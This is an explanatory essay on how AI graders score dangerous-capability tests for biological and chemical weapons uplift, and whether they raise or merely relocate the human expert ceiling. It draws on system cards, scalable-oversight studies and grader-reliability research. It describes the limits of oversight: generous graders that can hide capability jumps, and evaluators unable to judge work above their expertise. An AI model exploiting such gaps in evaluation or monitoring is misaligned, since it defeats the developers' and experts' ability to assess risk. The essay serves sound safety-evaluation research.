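# Does AI-assisted grading of dangerous-capability tests raise the expert ceiling or only relocate it?

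## How AI models grade dangerous-capability tests, and where human experts run out

A dangerous-capability test measures whether an AI model could help someone do serious harm, for instance by making a biological or chemical weapon or breaking into computer networks. AI companies run these tests before releasing a model, and independent groups run their own. The companies use the results to apply their safety frameworks, written policies that set stronger safeguards for higher levels of capability. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, calls its levels High and Critical. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2.

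Some of these tests need no judgement to mark. A multiple-choice question has a set correct answer. In a capture-the-flag exercise, a common test of hacking skill, the model has to recover a hidden string of text from a vulnerable machine, and a script can check whether it did. But multiple-choice questions are less realistic, because someone planning an attack has no list of options to choose from, and a model can sometimes find the right option by elimination. So testers also ask open questions. OpenAI, for example, converted 108 multiple-choice questions about faulty laboratory procedures into short-answer questions to make them harder and more realistic.

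Open-ended answers have to be read to be graded, because matching keywords is unreliable. Suppose a question describes a baker who dissolved yeast in near-boiling water and got a flat, dense loaf, and asks what went wrong. "The heat killed the yeast" is right, and so is "the leavening organisms did not survive the first step", though the two share almost no words. "Too little yeast" contains the key word but is wrong. A specialist could mark fifty such answers in an afternoon, but testers put the same questions to many models, and many times to each. They therefore use an AI grader, a language model that scores the answers of another model or a person. The literature also calls it an "LLM judge" or "autograder".

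### One pipeline, step by step

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives a short example. The card is the safety document for two models that anyone can download and modify, and one of its tests consists of long-form questions about biological risk.

OpenAI wrote the questions with Gryphon Scientific, a firm it chose for its experience with dangerous biological agents in national-security work. The questions cover five stages in the creation of a biological threat: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. They come with detailed rubrics, which list the points an answer must contain or avoid and the marks for each.

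OpenAI then put the questions to the model under test, including versions it had trained to comply with unsafe requests, because a refusal shows little about what a model could do. (Developers call such versions "helpful-only" or "railfree".) The grader, a version of the older OpenAI model o1-preview that also lacked the usual safety measures, scored the answers using the rubrics. To check the scores, OpenAI compared them with the judgement of one trusted biosecurity expert, then adjusted the rubric and reworked the grader based on that expert's feedback.

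This pipeline uses human expertise twice, in the rubric and in the check on the marks. The grader, o1-preview, mostly adds speed. When the grader and the expert disagree, OpenAI changes the grader or the rubric, and it describes no step for cases where the grader was right and the expert wrong. It also does not report how often the two agreed, so readers cannot tell how much correction the grader needed. Every model OpenAI tested seemed able to pull together relevant information across all five stages, so the test probably does little to distinguish strong models from stronger ones.

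Adjusting a grader also changes the scores, which makes them harder to compare with earlier ones. In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI warns about a different set of safety tests that policies, graders and datasets change over time, and that readers should generally not compare scores across system cards.

That pipeline was the practice in 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), from 30 October, lists no test called long-form biorisk questions, though an entry called "biorisk knowledge" may cover similar material. It still lists the short-answer tests on laboratory procedures, along with newer tests in which the model predicts a biological property, such as how a protein will function. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from 17 November, has one group of biological evaluations for the High level and another for Critical. Anthropic's recent cards combine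 automated tests with panels of human experts, and the panels decide the hardest question.

### With a reference answer, with a rubric, with neither

How much a grader has to know depends on what it can look at besides the candidate's answer.

The grader often has a reference answer, which the testers take as correct. For the flat loaf this might be "the water was too hot and killed the yeast". The grader then compares two texts, which takes a good command of language and only a little knowledge of baking. An expert usually writes the reference, but it can also come from laboratory results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a model released that September, reports two tests with laboratory references, built with the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics. In one, the model studies measurements of some RNA sequences, predicts the measurements for others, and designs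 new sequences that should score even higher. In the other, it estimates whether each of 1,000 unpublished variants of a harmless virus shell, of a type used in gene therapy, will assemble properly. Dyno had the real results, so the marks rest on ground truth, meaning what is in fact correct, rather than on anyone's opinion.

This matters for the question of ceilings because graders can use a measured result to score work that is better than any person's. Dyno had given the RNA task to 57 people from the leading edge of the American job market in machine learning for biology. On the prediction part, one of the eight Mythos 5.1 attempts beat the best of them, and recognizing this didn't require anyone more capable than the model. OpenAI's Bio-Probe test, which Turner (2026) quotes at length in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, also relies on measured results. It uses 21 unpublished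 experimental results from seven academics and has the model estimate how likely each experiment was to support a given hypothesis. But 21 results is a small set, and no responsible laboratory will carry out a weapons plan to find out whether it works.

A rubric gives the grader a list of points to check instead of a whole answer to match. For the loaf, it might give two marks for blaming the water temperature and one for naming a temperature that would work, and take one away for blaming the flour. Testers prefer rubrics for long answers because such answers can be good in many ways, but whoever writes the rubric has to foresee those ways. Anthropic reports a failure in a test of whether models can design DNA orders that get past the screening of gene-synthesis companies. The automatic scoring, which uses five criteria, may reject some valid approaches and pass some designs that would have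 no biological function. Because the errors run in both directions, the score can't show whether a model is safe or dangerous. Anthropic intends to drop the test.

Sometimes graders have no list of what a sound plan includes and must rely on their own knowledge. Anthropic's expert reviewers rated the help they got from Mythos 5.1 on a scale from 0, nothing useful beyond textbooks and simple web searches, to 4, rare insights of the kind a world-leading expert might offer. Anthropic calls this scale a rubric, but it only describes how good the help was. OpenAI did something similar for GPT-6.2 Astra, its flagship model. According to the card, as quoted by Turner, two leading experts in pandemic science tried to get new threat ideas from a railfree version and concluded that the model "shows weakness in our tests of open-ended biological threat ideation".

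### The expert ceiling

Experts can grade without an answer key only as long as they can tell good work from bad. The expert ceiling is the level of work above which human experts can no longer reliably tell a better answer from a worse one. It is a limit on their ability to judge answers, which is easy to confuse with a limit on their ability to produce them.

The Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, is a set of difficult virology questions, many of which require practical laboratory knowledge. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2 December 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61%, against an expert baseline of 21.6%. SecureBio tested a variant without OpenAI's blocking filters for biology and excluded refused questions, so the score reflects what the model can do, not what an ordinary user would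 get. Anthropic reports a similar result for Mythos 5.1, which scored 58% against an expert average of 22.1%.

GPT-6.2 Astra scored nearly three times as high as the experts on this test, but anyone with the answer key can tell which of its answers were right and which roughly 39% were wrong. Grading the test is therefore not above the expert ceiling.

Experts can write a test that other experts fail. For OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench, scientists with PhDs wrote down 52 procedures they had personally used in the laboratory and devised three questions about things going wrong in each. When 12 other PhD scientists took the test, the 80th-percentile score was 36.4%. The question writers had hands-on experience of their procedures, which the test-takers mostly lacked. Pooling experts' answers also helps. On another OpenAI test, about know-how that rarely gets into print, the 80th-percentile expert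 scored 63% and the experts' consensus answers scored 80%. A single specialist's ceiling can therefore be well below that of a well-chosen group, and any claim that a model has passed "the experts" depends on which experts and how many.

Human expertise limits grading most clearly when the work has no answer key, as Anthropic's two thresholds illustrate. A model meets CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then deploy chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. These are known weapons, so assessors can compare the model's help with what specialists already know. CB-2, which Anthropic had recently revised (*Risk Report*, August 2026), concerns novel weapons. A model meets it if a well-resourced team could use the model in place of one of the few world-leading specialists the team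 would otherwise have to recruit. Grading a candidate for CB-2 therefore requires someone who can recognise world-leading work in a field where few people do such work.

As a precaution, Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having CB-1 capabilities, but it judged that the model does not reach CB-2. The company considers its automated tests necessary but not sufficient for that judgement, and it bases its reasons largely on what human reviewers saw: weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement, misreported conclusions from the literature, and overconfident estimates. Outside reviewers of the card think the human-run evaluations may have involved fewer than ten experts. Only three covered chemistry. Two rated the model's help as comparable to a knowledgeable expert's, while the third found it a very weak assistant and gave it 0. The biologists' median score was 2 out of 4, meaning its help saves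 an expert meaningful time, and no reviewer gave a 4.

The split among the chemists shows how little a panel of three can settle. If one of them had answered differently, the result for chemistry would have changed, and there was no answer key to check their ratings against. The split doesn't prove that they had reached their ceiling, because each reviewer rated a scenario that he or she had developed with the model. The three were therefore rating different work, and one may have had a bad session or asked worse questions.

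A planning exercise from the same card comes closer to the limit of what human experts can judge. Five teams, each a PhD biologist paired with a specialist in using language models, had 16 hours to work out how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two teams included a plant-disease specialist and three had general microbiologists. Independent experts scored the specialist teams slightly higher overall but could not reliably tell specialist work from generalist work, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic and its partner, Frontier Design Group, conclude that the model had largely closed the gap in expertise. That may be right, but the same result would appear if a real gap remained and the graders missed much of it. One detail in the card hints at this second explanation. The specialists noticed a trade-off between resistance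 genes acting on connected pathways, which the model had not flagged. Five teams are too few to decide between the two explanations.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, again places the model at CB-1 and short of CB-2. So does the November card for Mythos 5.2, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and discusses in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. The planning exercise had nine participants in all in the September card. In the November card, it had 16 in a scenario about viruses that infect bacteria and 16 in one about rare-earth elements. The graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, but no report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 on feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees with the CB-2 decision but complains that Anthropic has not made clear what higher number would have changed it. He also doubts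 that the method will catch a sudden jump in ability ahead of time.

Those low marks suggest that the best experts can still find fault with the models' work, and that their ceiling is somewhat above its current level. The ceiling is lower for everyone else. In the Mythos 5.1 exercises, reviewers found calculations that were off by a factor of ten or more, and yields and doses that were guesses. Users who knew enough to challenge the model tended to catch such errors, while the others carried them into their plans. If the models improve, fewer people will be able to catch their errors, and handing the job to an AI grader will become more appealing.

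People disagree about what AI-assisted grading would achieve. Some think it raises the ceiling, because experts working with an AI grader can reliably tell apart answers they could not tell apart alone. Others think it only relocates the ceiling, because the grader's knowledge becomes the limit. A third view is that the experts remain the limit, because the grader marks against their answer keys and rubrics and can be no better than those.

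## The view that AI graders extend what experts can assess

The hope that AI could help people judge work they can't judge alone predates AI grading of dangerous-capability tests. Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight or, more recently, amplified oversight. The Google DeepMind paper *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) describes the aim as combining people and AI to supervise AI systems even as those systems overtake human experts.

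Four arguments support the view that AI graders raise the expert ceiling. An AI grader covers more fields than any one expert. It applies a rubric the same way to the ten-thousandth answer as to the first. It can point out flaws that a person then confirms, and it can expose mistakes in the answer key. Each argument depends on a different premise, and much of the evidence comes from work that experts could have judged unaided, given more time or more colleagues.

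### Breadth

A complicated plan usually draws on several specialisms. Suppose a candidate model writes a plan for a large sourdough bakery. A microbiologist approves the fermentation schedule and an engineer approves the ovens, but neither notices that the ovens will warm the room well past the temperature the schedule assumes. A grader with a working knowledge of both subjects might notice. Weapons-relevant answers combine specialisms in the same way. OpenAI's long-form questions covered stages from ideation to release, and few specialists would know every stage equally well.

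Physics offers good evidence that a single model can have this kind of breadth. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (*TheoPhysEval*, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from specialists in areas as far apart as fluid flow and black holes. They believe no physicist has the expertise to attempt more than a fraction of them. GPT-6 Astra, working with web search and ordinary computing tools, got 49 right for under $3 each on average. Without web search, it and Claude Opus 5.5 each got 46, so most of the necessary knowledge was already in the models.

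Extending this to grading assumes that the model's knowledge is deep enough in every field it covers, and that a model able to answer questions can also judge other people's answers. The first assumption looks safe for physics calculations but less safe for practical virology, since GPT-6.2 Astra got about 39% of the questions on SecureBio's test wrong. Each physics problem also belongs to a single specialism, so these problems don't test for faults like the one in the bakery, which arise where two fields meet.

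Even if both assumptions hold, breadth only lets the assessor surpass an individual expert. The microbiologist and the engineer would probably discover the overheated room if they talked for ten minutes. A broad grader saves testers from having to assemble the right people, which is very useful when a panel has only three chemists, but it still grades at a level experts can reach together. To show that it exceeds that level, a tester would have to compare it with a full panel whose members confer. *TheoPhysEval* doesn't make that comparison, because it scored numerical answers against a key and used no AI grader.

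### One rubric, thousands of answers

Human graders get tired, can interpret the same rubric differently, and are slow. In a pilot at RAND, an American research organisation, three research assistants each took about four hours to mark 48 biology answers, or five minutes an answer. At that pace, 5,000 answers would take one person more than 400 hours. To argue that AI graders help with these problems, one need only assume that they apply the rubric about as accurately as the people they replace.

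RAND has tested this twice. Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, asked 11 language models knowledge questions and had them write protocols for common laboratory techniques. An AI grader scored the answers against the researchers' rubrics. GPT-4 and Claude Opus 3 scored highest, and in preliminary checks the grader matched human experts. Persaud and colleagues wanted a more rigorous study of the grader's accuracy before drawing firm conclusions.

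The second study was larger. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, compared five ways of setting up a grader on four collections of answers that experts had already marked:

- 235 argumentative essays by school pupils;
- 596 model responses to harmful requests, marked for how far the model complied;
- the 48 biology answers, which came from the earlier RAND work;
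- 70 attempts by AI agents to order DNA through a supplier's software interface.

In the simplest method, the single rubric, the grader receives the experts' rubric and the answer together and returns a mark. In metaprompting, a model first rewrites the rubric to make it more explicit. Criteria decomposition breaks the rubric into a tree of weighted sub-criteria. The list-of-items method has the grader check one point at a time and adds up the results. The last method uses a program called DSPy to tune the grader's instructions on practice answers written by other models.

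Dev and colleagues measured the average gap between the grader's mark and the experts' mark, scaled so that tests with different marking schemes can be compared. An error of 0.10 means, roughly, that the grader was off by a tenth of the scale. These are the errors for GPT-4.1, with two comparisons underneath:

| | School essays | Harmful requests | Biology answers | DNA-ordering attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
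| Single rubric | 0.134 | 0.098 | 0.120 | 0.038 |
| Metaprompting | 0.131 | 0.436 | 0.129 | 0.133 |
| Criteria decomposition | 0.136 | 0.235 | – | – |
| List of items | – | – | 0.144 | 0.086 |
| DSPy | 0.202 | 0.469 | 0.122 | 0.188 |
| Baseline AI grader | 0.286 | 0.346 | – | 0.129 |
| Non-expert people | 0.159 | – | 0.187 | – |

The baseline was Prometheus, an open model built for grading, except on the DNA-ordering attempts, where it was a small version of GPT-4.1. With a single rubric, the full GPT-4.1 cut the baseline's error by 25 percentage points on the harmful requests and by 9 on the DNA-ordering attempts. It also did at least as well as the non-experts, using less than a thousandth of the time and money. The human comparison used only three people per test. Once the researchers allowed for differences between markers, the grader's lead on the biology answers shrank to 1.5 points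 and was no longer statistically significant. On the essays, it kept a significant lead of 3 points.

These results are good for large-scale marking, and they probably understate what current graders can do, since the study left out reasoning models and the models it used were well behind the best by the time it appeared. But they are about speed and cost. The study treated the experts' marks as the truth and counted every disagreement as the grader's error, so a grader that marked better than the experts would have looked worse than one that matched them exactly. Dev and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, since they suspect that wrong expert labels or ambiguous questions prevent some of their tests from registering further improvement. They recommend using such graders to replace or supplement non-expert markers.

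The 48 biology answers were also fairly easy to judge. They came from Mistral-7B, a small model, and doctoral-level biologists could probably spot their errors easily. A grader can match experts on such answers and still fail on the ones that experts find hard.

A better version of the argument rests on statistics. Suppose two candidate models differ in quality by 0.2 marks on a five-mark scale, and a marker's random error on any one answer is about 1 mark. If the marker reads 20 answers from each model, the random error in the difference between the two averages is about √(2/20), or 0.32 marks, which is larger than the real gap. With 2,000 answers from each, the error falls to about 0.03 marks and the gap is easy to detect. No expert will read 4,000 answers, so in practice the AI grader lets testers detect a difference that experts had missed.

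That gain is real but narrow. Grading more answers helps separate one model's average from another's, but it doesn't make the grader better at telling whether a particular plan would work. It also helps only if the errors are random. An AI grader that misreads a line of the rubric may repeat the mistake 4,000 times, and if the mistake favours one model's style, a larger sample only makes the wrong result look more certain. Three tired experts tend to make different mistakes. A large enough team of experts could in principle do the same averaging, so the added volume makes expert judgement cheaper and more consistent but doesn't extend what experts can assess.

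### Pointing out flaws

In the arrangements described so far, the AI grader gives the mark. It can instead point out possible flaws and leave the decision to a person. This fits the optimistic view better, because the person might notice something they would otherwise have missed.

In an early test at OpenAI, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained language models to write short criticisms of summaries (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, 2022). Each summary covered one aspect of a passage, usually a short story or a web article. One summary said a story was set in a medieval kingdom, and the criticism was that the setting is a video game. The passage ends by naming the king as "Minecraft Steve", so a reader who had missed this could check the criticism in seconds.

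People looking for flaws found about 50% more of them when they had the model's criticisms. In a test with deliberately misleading summaries written by people, readers with assistance found the planted flaws 50% more often than readers without it. Larger models' criticisms were more helpful, even though their own summaries were harder to fault. This trend matters because assistance that fell behind as models improved would be of little use for testing the strongest ones.

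This view depends on flaws being easier for people to confirm than to find, which Saunders and colleagues compare to confirming and finding bugs in software. They also found that as models grew, their ability to put a flaw into words did not clearly catch up with their ability to tell that an answer was flawed. An AI grader might therefore be right to give an answer a low mark but unable to give the expert a useful explanation.

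OpenAI returned to the idea in 2024, when McAleese and colleagues tested CriticGPT, a model trained to criticise code. Jain and colleagues describe the results as mixed: CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. If this held generally, there would be little reason to keep a person involved once the model was good enough.

Their own fact-checking experiments did find a benefit from combining the two. They used 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models, which careful human raters had labelled accurate or inaccurate. An AI fact-checker that searched the web and voted over 50 attempts agreed with the labels 87.7% of the time. Paid online workers agreed with them 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote.

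The AI lost its advantage on the 280 sentences where its verdicts were least consistent across 50 attempts. It was right on 60.5% of them, compared with 71.3% for the human majority. When the researchers gave just those sentences to people and kept the AI's verdict on the rest, overall accuracy rose to 89.3%. When they also showed those people the AI's search results and the quotations it had selected, accuracy reached 91.3%, with over a quarter fewer errors than the AI made alone.

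When the display included the AI's reasoning and verdict, people did better on sentences where the AI was right and worse where it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled. Showing only search results and quotations raised individual accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI was right, and did no measurable harm where it was wrong. This is a reason to show specialists on a grading panel the evidence behind an AI grader's mark before the mark itself, or instead of it.

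The benefit disappeared in a later round, when the pool of workers had more practice and individuals reached 82.7% accuracy without help. Evidence from the AI no longer made a significant difference, and the full display, with verdicts and confidence levels, made people less accurate. This counts against the optimistic view, because a virology specialist is more like a practised worker than a beginner. Fact-checking a sentence is very different from judging a laboratory plan, so the result may not carry over, but it is a reason to test AI assistance on experts before relying on it.

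Assistance comes closest to raising the ceiling, since people with the model's help judged correctly some things that they got wrong alone. So far, though, these people have mostly been ordinary readers and online workers, and the help let them do work that better-placed people could already do. A patient reader could have found the video game in the passage, and careful raters had supplied the correct labels in the Google study.

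Whether the same would happen with world-leading specialists probably depends on the flaw. An expert who had missed one of the tenfold miscalculations in the Mythos 5.1 exercises could redo the calculation as soon as a grader pointed it out. But if the grader warned that a strategy would fail in practice, the expert might be unable to check that without doing the experiment.

### Errors in the answer key

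Graders usually work from an answer key, and these keys contain mistakes. If a strong model can reveal the mistakes, assessors end up with a more accurate key than their experts first wrote.

*TheoPhysEval* provides the most striking case. The specialists who contributed its problems also supplied the solutions, working carefully and within their own fields. One spent about a day on a single answer, adapting calculations from a paper he had co-written. When the organisers first scored GPT-6 Astra, it appeared to have made several mistakes besides the one that was eventually confirmed. After looking more closely and consulting the contributors, they found subtle errors in the human solutions to those problems, and Astra's answer matched the corrected solution every time.

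Astra was the candidate here, though, and hadn't been asked to review anyone's work. A numerical comparison showed that its answer differed from the key, and people then worked out which was wrong. Chandra and colleagues considered using a language model to compare formulas but decided against it because it would have added another source of error. An automated analysis of the answers did come closer to what a grader would do. It revealed two problems whose wording left a convention open, and the organisers widened the key to allow for the different readings.

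A model's disagreement with the answer key is informative only if the model is usually right. Nearly all of Astra's apparent mistakes were errors in the key, so each was worth an expert's attention. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a weaker model, got 27 of the 50 problems right under the same conditions. Rechecking the key for each of its 23 failures would mostly have confirmed that DeepSeek was wrong.

Larger-scale evidence comes from *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a set of very hard questions collected from specialists in many subjects. In 2025, FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI tools for science, audited the biology and chemistry questions using human review and AI-backed analysis. It found that about 29% had answers that were misleading or that the published literature contradicted, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam"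 chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The article doesn't separate what the human reviewers and the AI each contributed, so the figure can't be credited to AI alone.

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a later audit by researchers at Alibaba, gives a much clearer division of labour. Outside specialists first judged each question, its answer and the reasoning behind it. Several leading models then tried the question eight times each, and the team compared their answers with the answer key. In-house experts used the specialists' judgments and the model results to decide whether to accept the question. If a question needed repair, two independent expert teams proposed corrections, models suggested alternatives and checked for consistency, and the in-house experts again made the final decision.

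Of the exam's 2,500 questions, 668 passed unchanged and 1,143 passed after revision. The revisions sometimes corrected the question or the reasoning, not only the answer. Eight models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average on the new version, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions where the original wording or answer had been wrong. Such errors could be worse in a dangerous-capability test than in an ordinary benchmark, because a faulty answer key makes a strong model look less capable than it is.

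But a wrong answer key doesn't prove that the right answer was beyond human experts. The Decoder reports that reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), a study of physics reasoning, reports 16 wrong or unphysical reference answers in a manual review of 99 questions from the exam. Many of the errors the audits caught may simply have gone unnoticed because nobody had checked the answers properly.

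The errors in the physics solutions are harder to dismiss, because the contributors knew their problems well. They had missed the errors on their own but corrected their solutions once they knew where to look. So a strong model can extend what experts can assess, as long as the experts can follow the correction.

Zhai and colleagues also found a limit to this approach. After the specialists, the models and the in-house experts had worked on the questions, 689 remained uncertain. Some required knowledge the team lacked, and on others the experts could not agree. The models could produce answers to these questions too, but nobody involved could tell whether the answers were right. The team released the questions, each labeled with the kind of expert it still needs.

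## The view that the limit moves to what the grader knows

On the second view, AI grading moves the limit on what assessors can grade from the experts' knowledge to the grader's. When an AI grader has no reference answer and the question is beyond it, it is in much the same position as someone who can't read Finnish judging an English translation of a Finnish letter. That person can tell whether the translation reads smoothly, but not whether it is accurate. The grader can likewise respond to an answer's fluency, organisation and confidence, and it will still return a mark, but the mark is weak evidence of whether the answer is correct.

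The new limit may well be higher than the old one. GPT-6 Astra's results on *TheoPhysEval* suggest that it may know enough to mark a wider range of physics than any one physicist could. Supporters of the second view can accept this, because they claim only that a limit remains and that assessors can't easily see where it is.

### Grading questions the grader could not answer

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, tested the claim directly. They recruited financial professionals to write 160 questions about business and finance, each with a full worked answer. One question is about how a two-year telephone lease affects a company's accounts. Each question-and-answer pair took about an hour to write, clean up and verify.

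Krumdick and colleagues added 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, a widely used test of chatbots. GPT-4 had written the reference answers to these questions, and 15 of the 40 were wrong or reached the right result by invalid reasoning. The researchers corrected these answers before continuing. A model's answer key is limited by what the model knows, just as its grading is, and nobody had caught these errors before the key went into general use.

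Six models answered all 200 questions, producing 1,200 responses. Human markers judged each response three times, with the correct answer in front of them, and failed any response that contained an error. The researchers then dropped the 14% of responses for which the markers reached no clear verdict.

Five of the six models also graded the responses. The sixth, Gemma 2 2B, couldn't keep to the required format. The graders marked each response correct or incorrect under three conditions: with no reference answer, with the grader's own answer as the reference, and with the human-written answer. The graders had already answered the same questions themselves, so the researchers knew which ones each grader could answer.

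They measured agreement with the human markers using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Without a reference, GPT-4o's kappa was 0.46 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.16 on questions it had got wrong. If a grader and an expert each passed half the answers, they would agree on about 50% by chance, and those kappas would correspond to agreeing on 73% and 58%.

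| Grader | Could answer: no reference | Could not answer: no reference | Could not answer: own answer as reference | Could not answer: human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Phi 4 | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.65 |

Four of the five graders lost most of their agreement with the experts on questions the graders could not answer themselves. The fifth, Yi 1.5, agreed poorly with the experts whether or not it could answer the question. The margins of error are wide, about 0.14 either way for GPT-4o's agreement score of 0.16, so the exact values matter less than the size of the drop.

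The drop alone doesn't prove that missing knowledge is to blame, because the questions GPT-4o failed might be harder for anyone to mark, and kappa tends to come out lower when nearly all the answers in a group are wrong. But neither explains why GPT-4o's agreement rose from 0.16 to 0.81 when it marked the same responses to the same questions with the right answer, the human reference, beside them.

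Having the grader write its own answer first had a more mixed effect. In a second task, the graders had to pick the right response from a pair in which the other was wrong. Writing its own answer first raised GPT-4o's agreement from 0.78 to 0.86 on questions it could answer, but lowered it from 0.30 to 0.16 on the others. This step seems to have made the grader stick more closely to the answer it would have given anyway.

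A reference doesn't have to come from a person, as long as it is correct. On questions GPT-4o had answered correctly, the five graders together reached a kappa of 0.46 with no reference, 0.61 with GPT-4o's verified answers and 0.69 with human ones. Experts can therefore save time by checking a model's answers instead of writing their own, though this still requires someone who is able to check them. Krumdick and colleagues recommend such checking as a minimum.

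This study doesn't cover work above the expert ceiling, because experts could answer all the questions and the researchers removed the responses that the markers found ambiguous. The graders are also old. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and today's best models would probably answer many more of the questions.

### Newer evidence

*LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer* (Chalamalasetti and Vajjala, July 2026) points the same way and suggests that graders without a reference are usually too generous. Chalamalasetti and Vajjala first checked what their graders knew about a task, then had them mark answers to it with and without a reference, in three languages. Without one, the graders gave too much credit to wrong answers. Adding the reference reversed up to 85% of their verdicts in some settings, and a comparison with a sample of human marks showed that the changes were generally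 improvements.

The 85% figure is the most extreme, but other studies also find large errors. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) reports that graders at their default settings accepted 62–87% of answers and passed 18–55% of the wrong ones. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) covers a subject closer to laboratory work, with 4,530 answers to 755 questions about a type of solar cell. Only about a fifth of the answers were right. The graders' reliability collapsed without the answer key, and having the key mattered far more than which model did the grading. Two small open models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, could not reliably tell right answers from wrong ones without it.

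A defender of AI grading could reply that nobody would use small models for an important test. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) is more informative here because it compares cheap graders with expensive ones. A leading model first turned each exam into a rubric. With the rubric, small graders and the most expensive ones gave the same answers the same scores, and the choice of grader accounted for only 0.2% of the variation in scores. Without it, scores rose, the graders disagreed more, and their scores began to depend on how much reasoning each one did. The paper concludes that "grading turns back into answering". Nearly all of the rubric's value came from the official answer.

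Graders are generous partly because a wrong answer often looks fine by itself. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) describes 12 graders rating responses to 5,000 prompts. Their ratings changed between runs and clustered near the top of the scale, because most responses seem strong when there is nothing to compare them with.

In a dangerous-capability test, a generous grader makes models look more dangerous than they are and hides differences between them. If it gives high marks to both sound and unsound plans, the score will barely move when a new model starts producing plans that would work.

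Supplying a reference doesn't remove the limit completely. *No Free Labels* found that graders often follow a false reference, but they can also ignore one that conflicts with their own answer. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced correct references with wrong ones and tested graders on answers that matched either the original or the replacement. A broad range of graders became much less reliable at marking against the reference they were given, because they relied on their own knowledge instead. Common changes to the instructions didn't fix this. The grader's own answer would often have been correct in that experiment, but in a specialised field the expert's reference could be correct and the grader's answer a popular misconception.

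### How an average hides the failures

Testers usually measure a grader's quality by the share of its marks that match the experts'. That share depends heavily on how many of the questions the grader can answer.

Suppose a grader marks correctly 95% of the time on questions it can answer and 55% of the time on the rest. If half the answers are right, 55% is barely better than tossing a coin. On a test where the grader can answer nine questions in ten, its overall accuracy is

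0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 55% = 91%.

On a harder test, where it can answer only three in ten, the same grader gets

0.3 × 95% + 0.7 × 55% = 67%.

The grader is the same in both tests. A team that checked it on the first test and used it on the second would believe it was right 91% of the time, when it was wrong on a third of the answers in the second test. This mistake is easy to make because experts can only check a grader on answers they can mark themselves, and those tend to be the easier ones.

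A better model doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 61% on SecureBio's virology test. If it graded other models' answers to those questions without the key, and had the same two accuracy rates, it would be right about 79% of the time. A later model that could answer 90% of the questions would be right 91% of the time, even if it were no better at grading the questions it couldn't answer.

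Reporting the two rates separately would show the difference, but measuring the rate on questions the grader could not have answered itself takes many labels. In a check of 100 answers from the first test, only about ten would be to such questions. If the grader marked six of those ten correctly, it might be guessing, or it might be fairly good but unlucky.

Krumdick and colleagues conclude that testers can trust a grader if it can answer the question or has a correct reference. But to find out whether the grader can answer a question, testers need to know the correct answer. Above the expert ceiling they don't, so they can't separate the questions the grader can answer from those it can't. In the fact-checking experiments by Jain and colleagues, the AI was much less accurate where its verdicts varied over repeated attempts. Looking for such variation helps testers catch the questions on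 which a grader is unsure, but not those on which it is consistently wrong.

### How many expert labels a grader can save

If testers know that a grader makes mistakes, they can try to correct for them. Usually, the grader marks every answer and experts mark a small random sample. Say the grader passes 70% of 10,000 answers. Experts mark 100 of the 10,000 and pass 60, while the grader passed 72 of the same 100. The grader was too generous by 12 percentage points on the sample, so the corrected score for all the answers is 58%.

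Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, worked out how much expert labour such corrections can save. They assume that each answer is either right or wrong, that the grader passes or fails it, and that the testers want to estimate the candidate's true average score. The testers have expert labels for a small random sample of answers and as many of the grader's marks as they like. They may use any unbiased correction method, meaning one whose errors average out to zero over repeated samples.

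The saving, τ, is the number of times more expert labels the testers would need to reach the same precision without the grader. Dorner and colleagues prove that

τ ≤ 1 / (1 − ρ²),

where ρ is the correlation between the grader's marks and the true ones. Its square, ρ², is the share of the variation in the true marks that the grader's marks account for, and experts have to settle the rest. If ρ² is 0.9, a tenth of the variation remains and testers can manage with as little as a tenth of the labels. If it is 0.5, they need at least half.

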